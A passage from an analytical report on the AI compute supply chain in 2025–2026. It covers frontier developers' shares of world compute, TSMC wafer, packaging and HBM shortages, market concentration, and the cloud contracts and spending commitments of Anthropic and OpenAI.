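| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 4% | 5% |
| All five (6.1 million H100e) | 38% | 51% |
| Everyone else | 62% | 49% |

There is little evidence on delays. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. This supports the shorter delay, but server assembly can add time before a cloud company receives the servers.

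The 51% is slightly too high even as a share of the smaller world figure. The estimates for Google and Meta assume a typical delay of about one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, Google DeepMind would have had about 1.26 million H100e and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 0.84 million. The five would then total 5.6 million, or 47%. Counting the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models would raise that share by up to three or four percentage points.

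Other organizations therefore used about half or more of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but these users likely include smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and organizations that use AI to recommend content, generate video or do research in biology and robotics. Frontier developers can bid for this capacity and seem to have done so. GPU rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

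If supply is fixed, everyone responds equally to price, and the one-quarter delay applies, the displacement formula implies that users outside the five developers give up 0.69 units for each extra unit OpenAI obtains. The other four developers together give up the remaining 0.31, including about 0.08 from Anthropic.

But outside users may not respond to price as developers do. Meta's recommender systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta is very unlikely to shut them down to save on chips. A start-up running an open-weight model may have much less money to spend. If outside users cut back half as readily as the four developers, the developers lose 0.47 units instead of 0.31. If outside users cut back twice as readily, the developers lose 0.18.

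These calculations treat all installed chips as one market, but long-term contracts cover much of the existing capacity. Over a few months, developers can compete only for new chips, capacity whose contracts are ending, and capacity that its current user agrees to give up, as SpaceXAI did with Colossus 1.

### Owners and users

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used compute equivalent to about 2.9 million Nvidia H100 chips and owned almost none of it.

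Google owned more than three times as much AI compute as Google DeepMind used. Part of the gap is chips that Google had bought but not yet installed, because the ownership figures include all delivered chips and the usage figures include only running ones. Counting only running chips, Google still had more than twice as much compute as Google DeepMind used.

Epoch AI assigns owners informally because outside investors sometimes own part of a data center and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. Its figures also leave out chips smuggled into China. Neither problem affects the main contrast, which is that a developer that wants more compute usually has to get it from one of a few large owners, while far more users would otherwise have had that compute.

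### What changed in 2026

The comparison of all five developers is now a year old, and Epoch AI has no formal forecast of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute for the end of 2026. Partial figures show that the totals have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July.

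Shipments of Google's chips have grown even faster, at least recently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are more powerful. By median estimates, this was more compute than any of the five developers was using nine months earlier. Google also supplies TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so it isn't clear from these figures who will use the chips.

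Anthropic has been closing the gap with OpenAI in compute spending. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was close to 80% of that average, though OpenAI's spending probably also rose during the year.

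Part of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending went on higher prices. Its amended prospectus says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives this spending as the main reason that a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third, although a $2 billion non-cash charge for an employee donation program contributed. Anthropic's compute therefore probably grew less than its compute spending between those quarters.

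Additions at individual sites provide a rough check on the growth in Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier in Indiana grew by around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Together these additions equal 40% of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025.

By mid-2026 SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e. After SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1, up to 1.1 million remained for its use, well above its December total. A rental to Google that began in October was due to reduce that by about 280,000, but Epoch AI forecast that Colossus II would grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. SpaceXAI's share will depend on how much SpaceX rents out.

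In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026 while the world total tripled. Assuming the one-quarter delay, that would raise their combined share from 18% to about 24%. If those growth rates continued, the two companies would have most of the world's compute within several years. This forecast is older than the spending figures, and nobody has yet published a chip count that could confirm it.

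### Research and customers

A developer's total compute covers both research, which includes training models, and inference, which serves users. In 2025 OpenAI, with roughly one billion users, split its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 it used more than half for research, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI collected. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports, based on the company's October 2026 prospectus, that its compute bill for the first half of that year was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving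 customers.

If spending is a fair guide to how each developer divided its chips, OpenAI had about 0.87 million H100e for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had about 0.72 million. That gap of 0.15 million is much smaller than the 0.55 million gap in their total compute. Epoch AI's looser evidence for Google DeepMind suggests about 1 million for research. The three may therefore have had fairly similar amounts of compute for producing new models.

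The split between research and inference also affects what a developer loses when it can't get more compute. A developer short of inference capacity has to slow its service or tighten customers' limits, which reduces revenue now, while one short of research capacity runs fewer experiments and may have a weaker model later. Developers can usually move some chips from one use to the other. When Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits in the spring of 2026, the company was still spending most of its compute budget on research. It could have shifted more of that capacity to customers, but it rented Colossus 1 instead. The size of the shortage therefore depended partly on how much compute Anthropic wanted to keep for research.

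Anthropic's revenue helps explain why it was willing to pay so much. Rijo puts that revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than five times what Anthropic spent on compute to serve customers. The next unit of compute may earn less than the average one, but a company in that position can pay well above the usual price and still profit. In the displacement formula, such a company has a low response to price.

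Training and inference don't always need the same capacity. A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, while separate data centers can answer different customers' requests. Colossus 1 was hard for SpaceXAI to combine with its other sites, but Anthropic could use it for inference without connecting it closely to the rest of its fleet. Two developers may therefore compete for large connected clusters but hardly at all for smaller sites, or the reverse.

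This distinction may be weakening as researchers hand more of their work to AI agents. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. An agent that writes code for an experiment uses inference in much the same way as one working for a customer. As researchers rely more on such agents, they will compete more directly with customers for the same chips.

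## Chip manufacturing: wafers, memory and packaging

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep multiplying their compute only if factories keep making more chips. In 2026, factories fell behind demand for all three main components of an AI chip: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Chip designers such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon usually order these components, rather than developers, so a developer's access depends largely on whose chips it uses and how much capacity that designer has secured.

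### Who makes the components

A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced dies, using processes labeled 5, 3 and 2 nanometers (smaller numbers are newer). The same production lines make processors for phones, laptops and servers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used for all their AI chips.

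TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. Adding capacity for an existing process is faster. On its October call, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, that should start production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona factory was already finished, but the company was still installing equipment and didn't expect production until the third quarter of 2027. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work, which is quicker but reduces capacity for 5-nanometer chips, including many AI chips.

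Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. AI chip designers buy nearly all HBM, but every electronics maker needs DRAM, and both start on the same kind of wafer. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory. Building a new memory factory usually takes two years or more, so the quickest way to increase HBM production is to divert wafers from other memory.

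TSMC's CoWoS dominates advanced packaging, although Intel and the packaging companies ASE and Amkor offer alternatives. Packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer capacity. According to Epoch AI, TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. TSMC's total wafer capacity has grown by less than 10% a year over the long run.

### What AI chips used in 2025

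Epoch AI provides the best evidence on which component limited chip production. It estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

Epoch AI started with the number of chips of each type that the four companies sold, added chips that were finished or under way but unsold, and worked out how much of each component all these chips needed. The calculation also has to include waste. When packaging fails, the die already attached is lost too, so for logic

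wafers needed = chips made / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Chips per wafer" is the number of chips a wafer would supply if every die worked, and yield is the fraction of dies that pass testing. The packaging formula is similar but leaves out die yield. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because the best data on total supply are sales figures.

Suppose a designer makes a million chips. If one logic wafer has enough dies for 30 chips, 70% of the dies work and packaging succeeds 95% of the time, the designer needs about 50,000 logic wafers. A packaging wafer holds fewer chips, say 15, because each package must also have room for memory, so the designer needs about 70,000 of those. With these made-up numbers, the designer would use about 1.3% of the advanced logic wafers made in 2025 but 11% of the year's CoWoS capacity.

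A chip sold in April probably went through packaging in February, so it used capacity in the first quarter, not the second. Epoch AI therefore shifts each chip's needs back by the typical delay before comparing them with supply. As in its estimates of developers' compute, it runs the calculation many times to allow for uncertainty, in this case about yields, prices and delays.

A more detailed version of the study gives slightly lower shares of 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. It assumes a shorter delay for logic and estimates a larger total supply, about 3.8 million advanced wafers instead of 3.2 to 3.5 million. Both versions imply that the AI chips used close to 400,000 wafers. Outside estimates are similar. JP Morgan, for example, put AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000.

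These shares suggest that packaging and memory were the steps that limited production. A chip designer could try to get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, who were using far more of them, but to get more HBM it mostly had to outbid its own competitors.

Epoch AI's figures are stronger evidence of a shortage for packaging than for memory. It compares CoWoS use with the capacity of the plants, so a share near 100% means almost no capacity was left. It compares HBM use with HBM sales, so AI chips' share of about 90% doesn't show whether the memory factories had spare capacity. The evidence that HBM was short is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Logic wafers may also have been hard to get, despite AI chips' share of only 12%. A summary by VectorShift of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call lists capacity as very tight for both wafers and packaging.

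The main bottleneck also shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter, but their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded quickly. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Much of that increase came from Nvidia's newer chips. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the older H100.

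### Different chips from the same factories

Epoch AI estimated how much the main chip families drew on the same packaging and memory in 2025. Amazon's packaging share is the total for all four minus the other three shares.

| Designer | Main AI chips | TSMC process | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell | 5 nm family | 59% | 69% |
| Google | TPUv6, TPUv7 | 5 nm, 3 nm | 13% | 8% |
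| AMD | MI350 | 3 nm | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 5 nm | 7% | 6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic's overlap in chips was about 0.5 at most at the end of 2025, because OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia chips and about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2. Their overlap in packaging was close to 1.

AI chips made at TSMC don't always face the same shortage, because TSMC runs more than one kind of CoWoS. Blackwell uses a more complex version called CoWoS-L, while TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips use the older CoWoS-S. According to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, unsold CoWoS-S stock was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still in short supply. A developer waiting for Blackwell chips at that time would have gained little if Amazon had ordered fewer Trainium chips.

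The shares imply much stronger competition for memory than for logic wafers. If supply is fixed and every buyer responds equally to price, then by the displacement formula each extra unit of HBM for Google's TPUs would reduce Nvidia's supply by about 0.75 units. For logic wafers, the reduction would be less than 0.08 units, because Apple and other buyers would absorb most of the loss.

The HBM market nearly doubled in 2025, so buyers were not competing for a fixed supply. Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%, while the combined share of Google, AMD and Amazon stayed at about 20%. Nvidia's gain came almost entirely from other buyers, whose share fell from about 34% to 10%. Chinese companies were probably a large part of that group, and US export controls had cut off much of their supply. There is little sign that Nvidia took memory away from the chips that Google and Anthropic rely on, although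 Google, AMD and Amazon might have bought more if Nvidia had bought less.

### The shortage of wafers in 2026

TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the company's wafer supply, not electricity, was the main limit on AI, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Wei was more careful in June, telling reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

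By July both wafers and packaging were clearly in short supply. Wei said on the earnings call that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. An analyst said he and his peers assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometers and below exceeded TSMC's supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big".

Wafers became acutely short, and packaging, which had eased in 2025, tightened again. Wei described the bottleneck as moving back and forth between the two, with TSMC buying equipment for whichever was worse. Smaller items were also short, including the machines that test finished chips and the inexpensive chips that manage power in data centers.

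One reason for the wafer shortage is that AI chips have been moving to the 3-nanometer process. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the 5-nanometer family, but TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 had already switched, and Nvidia's Rubin generation also uses 3 nanometers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 1.4 million 3-nanometer wafers in 2025, out of 3.8 million for both processes. If all the AI chips made that year had needed 3-nanometer wafers, they would have used about 27% of that supply, instead of 10% of the combined supply.

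AI agents have added to the demand because data centers that run them need more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. TSMC makes most of these on the same advanced lines as AI chips. Wei said the company was working with customers to divide its wafers in a way that kept the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips in balance. An AI server needs CPUs as well as GPUs, so using every wafer for GPUs would leave some of them without CPUs.

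Packaging became tight again partly because its growth slowed. CoWoS capacity rose by nearly 90% in 2025, but the industry figures Epoch AI uses imply growth of only about 40% in 2026. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. A wafer would hold roughly a third as many of the largest packages as of today's, although each would contain more computing power.

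Other packaging companies could relieve some of this pressure. When analysts asked about EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, Wei welcomed it because it would let customers package more of the wafers they buy from TSMC. TSMC hasn't said how much packaging work has gone to Intel or to others such as ASE and Amkor. If these companies take on a lot of it, developers may get more chips for a while, but the additional orders will go to wafer lines that are already full.

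Most of the available evidence on memory in 2026 is about prices. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. He also said TSMC wouldn't suddenly raise its own prices four- or fivefold, because customers couldn't survive it. TSMC reported that rising component prices were hurting makers of consumer devices. In September a headline in the trade publication DIGITIMES cited Micron as saying that an AI "memory crunch" was changing the market through long-term deals and custom designs. This evidence is consistent with a severe memory shortage, but it doesn't show whether memory or wafers limited chip production more.

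The shortage showed little sign of easing by the end of the year. In September, TSMC's 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS capacity was still short (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). On its October call, TSMC predicted that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). Wei wouldn't predict whether the gap would then widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). On November 23, a DIGITIMES headline still described demand as exceeding advanced capacity (*台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求*, 2026).

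TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, particularly when investors are worried about AI spending, as they were in October and November. But its own spending supports what it says. In July it raised its capital budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from $52 billion to $56 billion in January, and it would lose a great deal of money if the orders didn't come. (Wei attributed part of the increase to more expensive equipment.)

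New factories alone won't allow AI compute to keep growing at its recent pace. On the July call, an analyst recalled a TSMC chart showing capacity for 3- and 5-nanometer chips growing by about 25% a year, and Wei replied only that the figure was now bigger. AI compute has been growing several times as fast. The rest of the growth has to come from chips that do more computing per wafer, or from wafers that would otherwise have gone into other products.

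Some of that shift may already be under way. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew 20% from the previous quarter, while its revenue from smartphone chips fell 4%. The fall could be due to a shortage of wafers or to weak demand for phones, which expensive memory helped cause. AI developers may therefore be taking wafers from phone makers indirectly, by driving up the price of memory.

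### Who gets the capacity

TSMC keeps its prices fairly steady and decides how much each customer will get. Customers tell it their plans years ahead, but TSMC doesn't take all their forecasts at face value. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may each plan to win the same business, and if TSMC built enough for all of them, some of its factories would stand idle.

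TSMC also checks whether its customers' customers are ready for the chips. It looks at data center locations, construction progress and rack supply, and it sent a team to the United States to examine power supplies. TSMC says it does this to avoid making chips that end up in storage. A cloud company with powered buildings is presumably better placed to get chips as a result, so a developer short of electricity could also lose priority for wafers.

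Chen's supply-chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity. Nvidia alone had taken an estimated 59% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had recently obtained more 3-nanometer capacity after sending more designs to be manufactured. That should help Anthropic, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips heavily, even though Anthropic didn't place the order.

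Designers can also secure supplies by booking early. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026, so a company that asked for capacity late in 2025 was already behind others. Under a long-term agreement, a buyer commits to volumes over several years. It may also pay part of the price in advance, which helps the supplier buy new equipment and makes it harder to give the capacity to someone else. These terms favor companies with a lot of cash and predictable needs.

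Chip designers can also buy parts early and store them. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in stock in January 2026. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for AI chips, equal to an eighth of what the world bought in the preceding quarter. This stock protects Nvidia from delays, but no other designer can use it while it is in storage.

Nvidia can also afford to pay more for memory than most buyers. HBM made up 60% of what the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, so if its price doubled, component costs would rise by about 60%. But Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, cost only about $3,480, and Nvidia sells the chip for many times that. A phone maker with thin margins has to cut back much sooner as memory prices rise.

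### OpenAI's memory agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI announced letters of intent for Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its program of very large data centers. OpenAI described 900,000 DRAM wafers a month as a production target for the two companies, while Samsung described it as the level OpenAI's demand might reach. That was around 40% of world production by common estimates at the time.

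A letter of intent is not a purchase, so neither description means that OpenAI had bought that much memory. If OpenAI did reserve close to that much, it would leave less for Nvidia, Google, and phone and laptop makers to the extent that the wafers came from existing production lines. Wafers from new factories would take little from other buyers.

Memory by itself is also of little use to a developer. Nvidia buys the HBM for the chips that OpenAI rents. To benefit directly, OpenAI would have to supply the memory to a chip designer, either for the chip it is developing with Broadcom or under an arrangement with Nvidia or AMD, and it would still need logic wafers and packaging. The agreements look most useful as protection against memory becoming the component that limits chip production, which was a reasonable worry in 2026.

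SpaceX may go further and make its own chips. SpaceX and Tesla have started a chip factory project called TeraFab, and Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. He insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. If SpaceX agreed, the project could add to the supply of chips without necessarily making SpaceXAI less dependent on TSMC.

### Concentration along the chain

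Markets become more concentrated along the supply chain from AI models back to the machines that make chips. Akimitsu measured this in 2026 with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), on which a score of 10,000 means a single seller.

| Step | Basis for the shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Activity on the OpenRouter platform | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Market share of the largest sellers | 2,030 |
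| HBM | Market share of the three makers | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share of about 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML as the only maker | 10,000 |

The model figure is the weakest. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between many companies' models, doesn't capture people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity there in July 2026. When Akimitsu instead counted the frontier models each organization produced in 2025, the index was about 490. Both figures are low, but neither measures how concentrated AI revenue or compute is.

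In memory, one company had about 57% of HBM sales, and the index of 4,174 implies that the other two had a little over a fifth each. A buyer that lost one of the smaller makers as a supplier could still buy from the other two, but the two smaller makers would struggle to replace the largest.

As expected, the index doesn't track shortages. TSMC had about 90% of advanced logic production throughout 2025 and 2026, which implies an HHI of at least 8,100. That number hardly changed as wafers went from tight to very short. Lithography has the highest possible index, yet in July TSMC said it saw no bottleneck in the supply of equipment for its expansion. (By October it was describing equipment as tight.)

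The index also doesn't track profits. Memory is much less concentrated than advanced logic, but if Wei's figure is right, at least one memory company has been earning a higher margin than TSMC. The three memory makers have let prices rise with demand, while TSMC says it has chosen not to. The index does show where buyers have few alternatives. If an accident closed TSMC's packaging plants, most of the world's developers would stop getting new chips.

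### China's partly separate supply

Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known part of the separate chip supply that Chinese developers use. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes logic dies for these processors, and these dies don't use TSMC wafers that could otherwise go to Nvidia or Google. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced machines.

Memory supply has been much less separate. In December 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Epoch AI. That would be enough for up to 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each. Epoch AI's supply figures fit this account. Buyers other than the four American designers took 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 but only 15% in the first quarter of 2025.

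Chinese companies could still use the stockpile after the controls began, but they no longer competed for most new HBM, which left more for American designers. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei's HBM supply will depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers can produce it.

The two chains meet again when Nvidia makes chips for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, which left the company with 600,000 to 700,000 that it couldn't sell there. At the end of the year Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock, probably intended for China once exports were approved. Those H200s contained almost 100 million gigabytes of memory, nearly as much as Samsung's December shipments if those were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks. Neither American nor Chinese developers could use that memory while the H200s were unsold.

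American chip makers also depend on China for raw materials. China produces about 87% of the world's silicon metal and 99% of its primary gallium. Gallium is a byproduct of processing aluminum ore, which many countries have, so Akimitsu argues that China's lead in gallium comes from its refineries rather than its geology. Other countries could build refineries, but until they do, Chinese export rules can disrupt chip production even for developers that buy nothing else from China.

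## Cloud contracts and renting from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so they contract with the owners for AI compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI compute as of November, including $730.4 billion signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion by Anthropic. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, had signed for $70.9 billion. Some of these amounts are minimums the buyer must pay, while others are maximums it may never reach.

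### How a contract becomes capacity

Developers reserve capacity in advance, often before the data center is finished. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months often use leftover capacity. Start-ups and smaller developers mostly sign for one to three years. The largest developers prefer contracts of four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

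Long reservations help the owner borrow money to build, particularly if the customer has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has such take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. With Google and Amazon, it must make up any shortfall below an agreed minimum. If the minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $8 billion of compute, it would still owe the other $2 billion.

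The supplier usually delivers the capacity in stages, and the contract sets out what happens if a stage is late. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Google got similar protection when it rented GPUs from SpaceX. WinBuzzer's *Google Taps SpaceX for $920M Monthly AI Compute Deal* (2026) reports that if SpaceX missed a September 30 deadline, Google could leave after a grace period or take less capacity for a lower fee. Under such terms the supplier bears the risk of construction delays, while the developer is still exposed if its customers don't need the capacity.

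Delays are common enough to matter. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A developer can cancel a late delivery, but in a shortage it may not find other chips.

Anthropic's large compute contracts differ in how easily they can be ended. Anthropic can end its main agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. With SpaceX, either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Anthropic can therefore leave the SpaceX contracts more easily, but if SpaceX leaves, Anthropic could have only three months to replace a very large amount of compute.

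### Who buys from whom

The table lists the main published commitments. Amounts are for the whole contract, and a dash means there is no known contract or no published amount.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250B | At least $44.9B | — | — | — |
| Amazon | About $138B | At least $110.0B | — | — | — |
| Google | — | At least $121.3B | Parent's chips | Rents | — |
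| Oracle | About $300B | — | — | — | — |
| CoreWeave | Rents | — | — | Rents | — |
| SpaceX | — | Up to $120.5B | Parent rents, about $30B | — | Parent's chips |
| Own or directly leased sites | Almost none | $125.2B in rent | Most of its compute | Most of its compute | Most of its compute |
| Main chips | Nvidia | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD | TPU | Nvidia | Nvidia |

The Anthropic figures are the most reliable because they come from its prospectus. OpenAI has no public filing, so its Amazon figure of $138 billion comes from subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for the two developers together.

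Anthropic's amended prospectus does not name all of its suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with filings by Anthropic's partners and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which names Anthropic in its filings but is not named in the prospectus.

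These amounts allow a rough estimate of the overlap index, which adds up the smaller of the two developers' shares at each supplier.

| Supplier | Share of OpenAI's contracts | Share of Anthropic's contracts | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 34% | 7% | 7% |
| Amazon | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| SpaceX | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Google and all others | 6% | 59% | 0–6% |

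The overlap is therefore between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on how many of the smaller suppliers the two share. Calculating Anthropic's shares from the larger total in its own filing would lower the overlap to about 0.17 to 0.23, while calculating them only from contracts that AIStockWire classes as non-cancelable would raise it to 0.29 to 0.35. These figures mix minimums with maximums and combine contracts of different lengths, so they describe the two developers' plans better than the chips they use today.

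OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from different cloud companies, so a construction delay at Oracle would hurt OpenAI and barely affect Anthropic. Both use Amazon, but they may not want the same machines there, since Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium chips. They still depend on the same chip-packaging plants.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Several different totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared within three weeks.

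| Filing | Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease obligations |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, updated |

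The October prospectus left the table of obligations blank, so journalists had to add up amounts from the text. Forlini arrived at $417 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arrived at $475 billion. Together these make $892 billion, very close to the total that Anthropic published a week later. Forlini and Kahn may have counted mostly different agreements, perhaps leases in one case and purchases in the other, although the match could be a coincidence.

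The latest figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. About half the total is due later, with payments running to 2045.

This total probably excludes Anthropic's agreement to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Sean notes that the table in the November 2 filing excluded it. If the latest table does too, the full amount is a little over $1 trillion.

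The multi-year totals can mislead readers about which suppliers matter most now. Sean spreads each cloud minimum evenly over its contract, which gives about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or roughly $34 billion in total. SpaceX's price of $3.1 billion a month comes to about $37 billion a year, more than the three minimums combined. Anthropic may spend more than the minimum with the big clouds.

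Anthropic can afford the near-term payments. The $70.7 billion due in the next year is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, but the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its shares went on sale. Whether it can afford the later payments depends on growth. Its costs are fixed for years ahead, while its income is much less certain. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

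This mismatch helps explain why a fast-growing developer can run short of compute. In December 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. A company that plans this way will usually need more compute than it has reserved, and has to buy the rest at short notice, when prices are higher and the only available machines may belong to a competitor.

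### Depending on suppliers that compete

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first and may "gain insight" into how its business runs, including how much compute it needs, according to Forlini. A cloud company that knows when a customer will need more capacity can guess when the customer plans to train a larger model. In price negotiations, it also knows how badly the customer needs the next delivery.

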